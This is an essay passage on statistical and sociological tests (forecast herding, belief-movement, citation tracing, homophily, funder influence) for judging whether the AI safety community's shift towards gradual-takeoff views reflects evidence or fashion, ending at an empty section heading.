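Economists have a test for copying that allows for shared evidence, but it works only for forecasts whose outcomes are known. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati applied it to stock analysts' earnings forecasts in *Who Herds?* (2006). Suppose the consensus forecast is $1.00 a share, and an analyst privately thinks earnings are equally likely to fall above or below $1.20. If the analyst publishes $1.20, earnings will beat the forecast half the time. An analyst who wants to stay close to the others may instead publish $1.10, which earnings will beat more than half the time. One who wants to stand out may publish $1.30, which earnings will beat less than half the time.

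The test averages how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and how often forecasts below it turn out too low. If analysts report honestly, the average is 50%. It falls below 50% if they herd and rises above 50% if they exaggerate their differences from the consensus, which economists call *anti-herding*.

Averaging the two frequencies protects the test against shocks that affect everyone. If an unexpected recession lowers all earnings, forecasts above the consensus might be too high 70% of the time, and those below it too low only 30% of the time. The average is still 50%, so the shared surprise doesn't look like herding.

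Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, which is the opposite of herding. The overshoot was large enough to matter economically, and analysts overshot less when they had more information. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann later applied the test to forecasts of new housing construction and also found anti-herding, which was associated with less accurate forecasts in Canada and the United States. A field with much disagreement may therefore contain less independent thought than it seems to, since some members may be exaggerating to get noticed.

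Forecasters herd in some circumstances. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found anti-herding in most industrial economies, but herding in a group of emerging economies and when uncertainty was high. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that stock analysts herd strongly after changing employers, with no significant effect on their accuracy overall. Newcomers to AI safety face both a new workplace and a very uncertain question, so these results are a reason to look for herding among them.

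Different methods can also lead to different conclusions about the same profession. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage houses, which change how many analysts cover a company for reasons that have little to do with the company's prospects. In the study's model, forecasts draw closer together as the number of forecasters rises only if each forecaster gains by staying near the others. The study found strong evidence of this incentive. Analysts could have an incentive to herd even if their published forecasts overshoot on balance, because other motives may outweigh it.

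Apparent imitation may also have causes other than copying. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) applied several tests to forecasts of inflation and growth and got conflicting results. Individual quirks and reporting errors could explain those results without any imitation. Forecasters who receive news late can also look like imitators, because they move towards the consensus as they catch up.

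Bernhardt and colleagues' test also misses information cascades, because it detects only people who publish something other than what they believe.

Nobody can run the test on takeoff forecasts until there is a takeoff to compare them with. An observer could instead test related forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, such as forecasts of AI benchmark scores or AI companies' revenues. The forecasters would have to date each forecast and record the consensus they had seen. People who herd on those questions probably herd on takeoff too, where they are even less likely to be proved wrong.

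### Paths of belief

Even when outcomes are decades away, an observer can study how people's probabilities change. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that can be run without knowing the outcome or the evidence people saw. It rests on the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something.

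*Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. *Uncertainty* is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, so it peaks at 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and falls to zero at certainty. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule and starts from a sound prior, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose a researcher's probability of a fast takeoff goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.9.

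| Change in belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Whole path | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The researcher moved about three times as much as the fall in uncertainty seems to justify. To see why the two should match on average, take a single change from *p* to *q*. A little algebra gives

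movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

A Bayesian can't predict the direction of the next change, because anyone who expects to be less confident tomorrow should already be less confident today. The average of *p* − *q* is therefore zero for every value of *p*, which makes the average excess zero too. A positive average excess means that people's beliefs tend to drift back towards 0.5, as they would if people often became too confident and then had to retreat.

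The equality holds only on average, so we can conclude almost nothing from one path. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two tosses of a fair coin, who starts with a 25% probability of two heads. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, so movement is 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, but half of all perfectly rational observers move more than that and half move less.

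A path is suspicious by itself only if it is very erratic. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a question that starts at 0.5 and is eventually settled, a Bayesian's total movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. The path in the table has moved by 0.50, far below that threshold.

Luck averages out over many paths. In an invented example, 100 independent paths have an average excess of 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the average is 0.4/√100, or 0.04, so the average is more than eight standard errors from zero. The paths can concern different questions and kinds of evidence, because the expected excess is zero for all of them. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using this approach only when the total movement in the data is at least 3.

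They tested it on probabilities that more than three thousand forecasters gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, and forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal after they removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. Random reporting errors also create excess movement, but they thought errors large enough to produce the forecasters' 20% excess were implausible.

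Excess movement could be a sign of fashion, because someone who counts each repetition of an opinion as new evidence will become too confident and may later swing back. But many other habits also cause it, including giving too little weight to what one already knew. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Researchers who follow a steady stream of minor AI results might therefore show excess movement without copying anyone. And people in a cascade will not show excess movement, since they draw correct conclusions from what others have said.

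Shared events are a further problem. A researcher who goes from a 90% probability of a fast takeoff to 20% has an excess of 0.56, which looks bad. But if fifty researchers made that change after the same surprising result, they would supply little more than one independent observation, and a surprising result can occasionally give even a Bayesian a large excess.

For takeoff, an observer would need repeated probability estimates from the same people for the same well-defined event, such as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. If the forecasters instead predicted how many years takeoff will last, they would also have to state how uncertain they were each time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however much they swing, could be normal for a Bayesian who thinks extreme outcomes are possible.

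### The shape of adoption curves

Even if individual probabilities aren't available, there may be data on the share of a community that holds a view at different dates. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, compares three ways a new practice or idea can spread and argues that each leaves a "footprint" on the adoption curve, even when people differ from one another.

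*Contagion* means that people adopt an idea after contact with someone who already has it. One way to look for it is to divide the fraction of the remaining people who convert in a year by the share who already held the view. Under simple contagion, this ratio stays roughly constant or falls if everyone is equally easy to convert. If some people are easier to convert, they tend to convert first and the ratio falls faster. If 10% of a field are gradualists and 5% of the rest convert in the following year, the ratio is 0.5. If 30% are gradualists a few years later and 30% of the rest convert, the ratio has risen to 1, which simple contagion can't explain.

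Under *social influence*, people adopt an idea once enough others have. Each person has a threshold, and the shape of the adoption curve depends on where the thresholds lie. If many researchers will call themselves gradualists only when 30% of their colleagues do, the view may spread slowly until it reaches 30% and then quickly.

In *social learning*, people adopt an idea once the experience of earlier adopters convinces them. Evidence builds up as more people adopt the idea and as they spend more time trying it out. Adoption can therefore stay slow for a long time and then speed up, even if few people have joined in the meantime.

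The shape of a real adoption curve is usually not enough to show whether social learning produced it. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, show that the typical curve fits social learning, but also fits a population whose members adopt at different times because their circumstances differ. Both explanations also fit the way an innovation spreads geographically. They conclude that telling how much each contributes requires more information about the context.

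The three mechanisms also don't correspond exactly to evidence and fashion. A sound argument can spread by contagion if everyone who hears it finds it convincing. Social learning is the closest to an evidence-driven process, but it relies on results from people who have tried the innovation, as when a farmer inspects a neighbour's corn, and no takeoff has happened yet to provide such results. Social influence is the closest to fashion. A leap at 30% would suggest social influence, unless an important AI result came out in the same year.

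To use these curves, an observer would need the share of gradualists at many dates, with converts counted separately from new arrivals, and a record of important AI results over the same period. Two or three surveys can show that opinion moved, but not which curve it followed, because almost any of the curves can fit three points.

### Who cites whom

Citations are more plentiful than surveys, and each one has a date. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, used them to identify when a scientific community comes to treat a claim as fact. They divided the papers on a question into clusters whose members tend to cite one another, then calculated the network's *modularity*, which is the share of citations that stay within clusters minus the share expected if papers cited at random. With two equally active clusters, random citation would keep 50%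 of citations within clusters, so modularity is 0.4 if 90% stay within them and 0.1 if 60% do.

Shwed and Bearman found that the divisions mattered less as consensus formed. Grantome, a database of research grants, records that they studied six claims now considered facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't. They also studied two questions that were contested at the time, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is linked to autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, their reply to critics, distinguishes three patterns. Climate researchers answered old questions and quickly moved on to new ones, smoking researchers in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions, and research on vaccines and autism stayed flat while researchers responded to irrelevant criticism from outside.

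*Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) objects to using citations as a sign of agreement, because the method treats every citation as friendly and a lack of citations as disagreement. A paper that cites a rival to attack it would count as evidence of consensus, and two groups that work on different topics would look like opponents. Labels can also affect modularity. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity generally rose in two HIV/AIDS journals over two decades, but fell sharply after they began to put discipline-like labels on all their articles in the late 1990s. The labels are unlikely to have made researchers suddenly agree.

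Even a perfect measure of agreement would reveal little about its cause. Modularity is more useful for estimating when a consensus formed. If gradualists and their opponents stopped forming separate camps well before any relevant result appeared, no such result can have caused them to agree.

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the citations behind a claim and checked what they supported. The claim was that a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in people with inclusion body myositis, a wasting disease. According to Good Authority's summary, *bias in citation networks*, his network had 242 papers and 675 citations, which formed 220,553 citation paths supporting the belief. Paths multiply quickly because if A cites B and B cites C, those two citations form three paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C).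 A reader who follows a few hundred paths may think the evidence is overwhelming when they all lead back to the same few experiments.

Greenberg found several ways this happened. One was citation bias, with 94% of citations to papers with original data going to those that supported the belief. In what he called amplification, papers with no data on the question repeatedly cited the belief. Some hypotheses also came to be treated as facts through citation alone, as each author stated them a little more firmly than the last.

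*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar problem in medicine. It examines a citation network built around 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. Their authors frequently cited one another, but only two citations went to an article that questioned whether the operation worked.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced two figures through 3,693 documents: irrigation's 40% share of the world's crop production and its 70% share of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents at the ends of the citation chains contained data. About 80% of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% of those for the water figure, led to documents that gave neither data nor a source, or didn't contain the figure. About 9% of the paths turned an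 uncertain claim into a definite one.

Puy and colleagues then estimated the true values from available data. Irrigation's share of wheat and maize was below 40% in four-fifths of their simulations, so the crop figure is probably too high. For water, 95% of the simulations fell between 70% and 85%, so 70% may be a little low. It is still roughly right, even though it spread through the same careless citation as the crop figure.

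Citation tracing can also make a field look worse than it is. According to *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, five of the six most-cited researchers on whether pools cause childhood asthma worked in one group, which may be because that group did much of the early work. Raw citation counts are also misleading because newer articles have had fewer chances to be cited. An article from 2003 had 26 citations and one from 2011 had 11, but the later article had received 92% of the citations it could have had, compared with 76% for the earlier one. An observer of the takeoff debate would likewise have to account for how many later works could have cited a recent essay before concluding that people ignored it.

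*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), by Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans, compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with a large set of automated experiments to test whether the structure of a research community predicts whether its claims hold up. Claims from a single paper held up 19% more often than expected by chance, and claims from several papers about 46% more often. Among claims that appeared more than once, those from communities with many shared authors and similar methods held up less often than those from independent teams with varied methods.

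This is direct evidence that repeated support is worth less when it keeps coming from the same people and methods. But the link is a correlation in one area of biology, where machines could check thousands of claims at once. We can't infer from it whether a particular claim from a centralised community is a fashion, and a young field may be centralised simply because few people work in it.

An observer could begin tracing citations in the takeoff debate with existing texts, as long as the network included forum posts and the links between them. For example, the observer could trace the claim that large discontinuities are rare in technology, and check whether each chain of citations ends in data, such as AI Impacts' list of cases, or only in someone's remark. The observer would also have to read each citation to see whether it was approving, and count how often gradualists addressed Yudkowsky's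 argument from human evolution. If gradualists cited only one another, that would suggest fashion more strongly than any count of supporters.

### Age and the deaths of leading scientists

Planck claimed that a new truth triumphs only after its opponents die, which implies that older scientists should resist new ideas more than younger ones. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by recording when 67 British scientists accepted evolution in the decade after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. Those who still rejected evolution in 1869 were older on average, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. Among those who accepted it, older scientists did so about as quickly as younger ones.

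Planck was mostly wrong about this case, since many older scientists changed their minds. The study fits Kuhn's view that arguments eventually persuade most scientists, but it doesn't show what changed these scientists' minds. A fashion could also have influenced both old and young.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin used a stronger design in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar fields whose leaders survived. A leader's premature death isn't evidence about proteins or cells, so if researchers were responding only to evidence, it should change little apart from the loss of that person's own work.

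After the scientists died, their collaborators published less in the scientists' fields, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

This comes close to the counterfactual test for fashion, because the people changed while the evidence stayed the same. But Azoulay and his colleagues counted publications and didn't measure beliefs. The outsiders may have disagreed with the leader all along and worked elsewhere, in which case the field looked more united than scientists' opinions were. The deaths also didn't change the remaining insiders' minds.

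The takeoff debate has had too few prominent participants for a study of this kind. An observer could look for milder cases, such as an influential writer leaving the debate because of illness, a confidentiality agreement or a new job in another field. If newcomers then started to favour other views without new relevant evidence, deference to the writer would be a likely reason for the earlier agreement. The observer would need dated views from people who joined before and after the departure, and from a similar group that had never followed the writer closely.

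### How well the signatures separate evidence from fashion

The table ranks the signs from most to least informative. The order is a judgement, because these studies don't measure how often each pattern appears in communities already known to have followed evidence or fashion.

| Rank | Signature of fashion | How an evidence-driven field could show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Views shift when an influential person leaves, or when people see others' answers, without new evidence | The person was also a source of good arguments, or other people weigh the same evidence better |
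| 2 | Citation chains end without data and avoid contrary findings | Authors cite a sound claim carelessly |
| 3 | Forecasts are biased towards the consensus | News reaches some forecasters late |
| 4 | The same people and methods supply most of the support | The field is young or specialised |
| 5 | Results agree more closely than their error bars allow | Teams share data or report cautious error bars |
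| 6 | Beliefs move more than uncertainty falls | People overreact to weak evidence |
| 7 | Adoption leaps once a certain share of people hold the view | An important result appears at the same time |
| 8 | Young people convert and older people hold out | The evidence relies on methods that young people know better |
| 9 | Citation camps merge | Any real agreement has this effect |

The top two tests are also the most practical for takeoff, because an observer can trace citations in existing texts and can collect forecasts before and after people see one another's without waiting for a takeoff. The tests of forecast bias and belief movement need more data. They can also miss cascades, which makes them useful alongside citation tracing. If researchers' forecasts and changes of mind looked unbiased while their citations kept leading back to a few people's opinions, a cascade would explain the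 pattern better than careerism would.

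## What few people and few funders do to the tests

Azoulay and his colleagues studied 452 deaths, and Danchev and his colleagues studied 51,292 published claims. An observer of the takeoff debate has far less data, because AI safety was a tiny field when opinion began to shift and is still small. Many of its members read the same forums, and a few funders pay for much of their work.

Small samples make every test less precise. In Bernhardt and colleagues' test, honest forecasters overshoot in the direction of their disagreement half the time. Suppose herding lowers that to 45%. With 10,000 independent forecasts, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the five-point gap is unmistakable. With 100 forecasts, the standard error is five points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

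### How many opinions a field contains

Even 100 forecasts may contain much less information than 100 independent ones. If *n* people estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one person's error. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The group is then only as informative as a smaller number of independent people:

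effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Seventy-five people answered a 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers. If their errors correlate at 0.3, their average is about as reliable as the average of three people with independent errors, because the effective sample size is 75/(1 + 74 × 0.3), or about 3.2.

| Correlation between errors | 75 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
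| 0 | 75 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 16 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the group. At a correlation of 0.3, adding a thousand similar people to the 75 raises the effective number from 3.2 to 3.3. Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 4.2, if that person's estimate gets about a quarter of the weight.

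The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair of errors has the same correlation, and that the observer takes a simple average. In real communities the correlations vary, because colleagues usually share more mistakes than strangers do. The formula also leaves out any mistake that the whole field is bound to make, such as the assumption about animal-like agents that Drexler thinks everyone shares. Nobody can measure the correlation between people's errors about takeoff until a takeoff happens, so the 0.3 is only an illustration.

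A low effective number means that a head count of gradualists isn't strong evidence, however they came to agree. It doesn't show that their view is a fashion, since shared evidence alone can also produce a low number.

### Agreement without influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin by asking whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because he copies Joey, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge they are both standing on is collapsing. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Ian is copying him. Someone who only watches them jump can't easily tell which explanation is right.

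The collapsing bridge is an example of common exposure, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. People who know each other tend to experience the same events. When OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers who shared an office could all read it in the same week. If their views on takeoff then changed together, they might have persuaded one another, or each might have reacted to the paper separately. An observer could check whether readers who had no contact with the office changed their views as much. That check fails when the exposure is private, as when staff at an AI company see an unreleased model.

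Homophily is harder to deal with. Suppose researchers who find arguments from economic history especially persuasive tend to befriend one another and, after thinking about takeoff for long enough, tend to become gradualists. Ana's conversion in 2018 suggests that she has this taste in arguments, and her friendship with Ben suggests that he shares it, so he is more likely than most people to convert in 2019. Ana's conversion therefore predicts Ben's even if they have never discussed takeoff.

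Shalizi and Thomas prove that if nobody has recorded the underlying trait, observation can't separate this pattern from influence without strong assumptions. Adjusting for Ben's earlier views doesn't solve the problem, and neither does adjusting for many background facts, unless they capture the trait. One study of how an online service spread among users of a messaging network matched people on 46 characteristics, but an unrecorded one could still explain part of the apparent influence.

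One-sided relationships don't reliably distinguish influence from homophily. Many newcomers read Christiano closely, while he can't have read most of them, so if their views track his earlier views more than his track theirs, he seems to have influenced them. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with homophily and no influence, and found the same kind of asymmetry. It can arise when the people whom others follow differ from their followers in the hidden trait.

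Influence can also make a trait look more important than it is. If economists in AI safety were mostly gradualists, an observer might attribute this to their training, even if one economist had become a gradualist for unrelated reasons and the others had copied that view.

The remedy is better data, such as a record of either the traits that lead people to befriend each other or those that lead them to a view. Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis used another design, which adds a third person who is as similar to the subject as the friend is but can't have influenced the subject. In the takeoff debate, this might be a member of Ben's circle who became a gradualist in 2018 but told nobody until 2020. If Ana's conversion predicts Ben's no better than this person's does, homophily is probably enough to explain the link between Ana's conversion and Ben's.

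### The reflection problem

Another difficulty remains even if an observer knows exactly who belongs to which group. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the economist Charles Manski named it the *reflection problem*. It arises when a researcher tries to infer whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. The average is made up of the members' behaviour, so the two will match whether or not there is any influence.

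Suppose each researcher's probability of a slow takeoff depends on the evidence they see at work and on what their colleagues think on average:

view = β × colleagues' average view + γ × evidence

If everyone in an organisation sees the same evidence, the average view must satisfy the same equation. Solving it gives

average view = γ/(1 − β) × evidence.

Suppose that staff at an organisation that experiments on language models put the probability 20 percentage points higher than people elsewhere do. The experiments might have added all 20 points, with no influence between colleagues (β = 0). They might have added 10 points, which colleagues doubled by reinforcing one another (β = 0.5). Or they might have added only 4 points, which colleagues multiplied by five (β = 0.8). All three explanations predict the same data, so interviewing more of the staff about their views would not show which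 is right.

Manski's 1991 working paper of the same title shows that an observer can recover β in this kind of model only if people's circumstances and group membership are moderately related. The calculation fails if either determines the other or if they are unrelated. To apply it to takeoff views, an observer would need people within each organisation to have seen different evidence, and the typical evidence to differ between organisations.

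The observer must also know whose views people pay attention to, because data on behaviour can't show this. Manski complained that researchers rarely ask whether people know what their supposed group is doing. He concluded that experiments and people's own statements about why they act as they do must keep an important role. His complaint matters for takeoff because, before anyone published a survey, a researcher could know what a few prominent colleagues thought but could only guess at the average view.

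### How money can move a consensus

A funder can change what a community believes without changing any individual's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the drugs could sometimes make the irregular heartbeats worse. His group judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

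Drug companies funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. Morganroth's views were the same before and after he worked with them, so the money hadn't corrupted him. But it allowed researchers like him to publish a lot, write textbooks and advise regulators, and their method became the default even among people without company money. When a colleague, Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial eventually showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

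Holman and Bruner built a model to check whether this could happen even if every researcher is honest. It extends Zollman's slot-machine model, in which scientists keep testing whichever option looks better. In their version, twenty researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. Each runs 50 to 100 trials per round. Their methods differ slightly, so the drug looks better by some methods than by others.

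A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is. The funded researchers immediately produce more of the data that everyone else learns from. The funding also changes which methods spread, more slowly, because researchers occasionally leave and each newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, with productive researchers more likely to be chosen. Suppose 19 researchers remain after a departure and each runs 75 trials. Each has a 5% chance of being the one whose method the newcomer adopts. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by one of them, that researcher's chance rises to 11%.

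The more the company spent, the less likely the community was to settle on the better option, although the money did not change how any researcher reasoned. The effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could no longer select among them by method.

Adding an independent funder made matters worse if it rewarded the most productive researchers, because the company's money had helped its favourites to qualify. It helped only if it ignored company-funded trials when judging applicants. The same problem could arise in any field where funders treat one another's grants as a sign of quality.

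Simulations show only that such a process is possible, but some evidence from real industries fits it. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), reviewers with soda-industry funding are much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. The paper also describes *industrial distraction*, in which a company supports sound research on other causes of a harm, such as how people use its product. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) points out that companies can also bias the record by supporting scientists whose topics and methods already suit the companies.

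### Fundable problems and the cancer-gene bandwagon

Funders can also move a field by making some problems easier to work on. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied the rise of the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. She defined a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people and organisations committing their resources to one approach. By this definition, people can join a bandwagon by changing what they work on, without changing what they believe.

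Before the mid-1970s, scientists had no way to test theories of cancer at the molecular level. Molecular biologists then developed methods for cutting, copying and reading DNA, and made them routine enough for other laboratories to use. Together with the oncogene theory, these methods gave laboratories what Fujimura calls *doable problems*, projects they could fund, finish and publish within a few years. One researcher described the work to her as a series of logical steps: identify the protein, clone its gene, then read the gene's sequence.

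Different groups joined for different reasons. Scientists who studied tumour viruses needed a new direction because a heavily criticised programme that had funded them was being broken up. The National Cancer Institute could use oncogenes to justify that programme's cost, and the institute's director found them easier to explain to Congress than molecular genetics. Students needed projects that would lead to jobs. One graduate student recalled a professor saying, "There's the funding, go for it."

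The US National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, when it created a category for them, and 648 projects worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since established researchers also learned to describe their work in terms of oncogenes. Fujimura concluded that by 1984 people were joining oncogene research mainly because it was a bandwagon. Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years, and its director defended the cut on scientific grounds.

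The oncogene bandwagon formed around an important discovery, for which Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus won a Nobel Prize in 1989. Career incentives and good evidence both favored joining it, and many scientists Fujimura interviewed were excited by questions that no earlier method could answer. Her interviews can show that both motives were present, but not how many people would have joined for the science alone.

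AI safety has had a similar surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. The publication Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who calls the surge misguided and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

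Few problems about takeoff itself are doable, but a bandwagon could still affect views about it indirectly. Gradualists have more reason to value experiments on today's models. If funders prefer those experiments, the funding will attract people who already find gradualism plausible, and those people will train the newcomers.

### Who pays for AI safety research

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its first AI safety grants to 2015, when very few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. Its grants for technical research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

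*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much each philanthropic funder gives. Many of the figures are best guesses, some money appears twice, and the bulletin leaves out what governments and AI companies spend.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
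| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders together | under $30 million | about $60 million |

On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares. That number is about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.7 for 2026. The 2026 estimate may well be wrong, because Coefficient Giving warned in its letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. If it stayed at $400 million and the other estimates held, Coefficient's share would be about a third.

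The bulletin doesn't cover the years when researchers moved towards gradualism. There were fewer donors then, so funding was probably at least as concentrated.

The newer funders aren't independent of one another either. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both help fund Lightcone Commons, another of the six smaller funders. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the grantmaker Austin Chen suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth also depends heavily on the value of AI companies (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). Employees of those companies are donors too.

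More such money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which Anthropic did in November 2026.

Rapid AI progress can be another common cause of safety funding and belief in rapid takeoff. It makes AI companies more valuable, so their shareholders can give more to safety research, and it gives researchers reasons to expect rapid takeoff. Funding and belief would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

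AI companies also influence research directly. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits on its own platform for safety work on models that anyone can download. Companies can also choose which of their findings to make public. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company held claims about how good AI would be to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

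Coefficient has contributed ideas as well as money. Cotra and Davidson, whose forecasts are prominent in the takeoff debate, both worked there until 2025. In its letter, Coefficient names the research organisations Forethought and METR as good places to do such work, and says it can support some of it. Coefficient also funds Transformer, the publication that reported on the field's insularity.

### Money for the other side

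Open Philanthropy funded organisations associated with both sudden and gradual takeoff. It granted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with sudden takeoff, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. It also made smaller grants to AI Impacts, whose search for discontinuities supported gradualism. In Holman and Bruner's model, a funder biases a community by supporting one method and neglecting the others. Open Philanthropy's grants do not easily fit a simple version of that model, at least for the years when gradualism was spreading.

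In the model, the outcome depends on how much each side can produce and how many newcomers it trains. A funder could therefore support both sides and still favour one by paying for larger training programmes on that side. To detect this, an observer would need to classify every grant by the recipient's views at the time, including grants to people who had no published view.

Two funders also offered money for arguments against their own beliefs. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for several questions about AI. It gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, and a 15% chance that humanity would lose control with catastrophic results if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that substantially changed one of these probabilities. FTX collapsed that November, before the fund awarded the main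 prizes.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023. Its staff served as judges, looked for essays that informed their thinking, and divided $225,000 among six winners. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that interest rates showed financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution isn't evidence for a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Most of the other winners argued that AI was less dangerous than Open Philanthropy feared. In announcing the winners, Open Philanthropy cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the essays, and it reported no change in anyone's probabilities.

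A funder that wanted only to hear its own views probably wouldn't have paid for these essays. But the contest is weak evidence about takeoff in particular, because its questions were about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, not how quickly AI would improve afterwards. Pope's essay does address takeoff, but it criticizes the argument from evolution that Yudkowsky had used against gradualists. The prize money was also only about 0.5% of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical AI safety in 2024, so it could have done little to offset any bias in the regular grants.

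### What funder influence would look like

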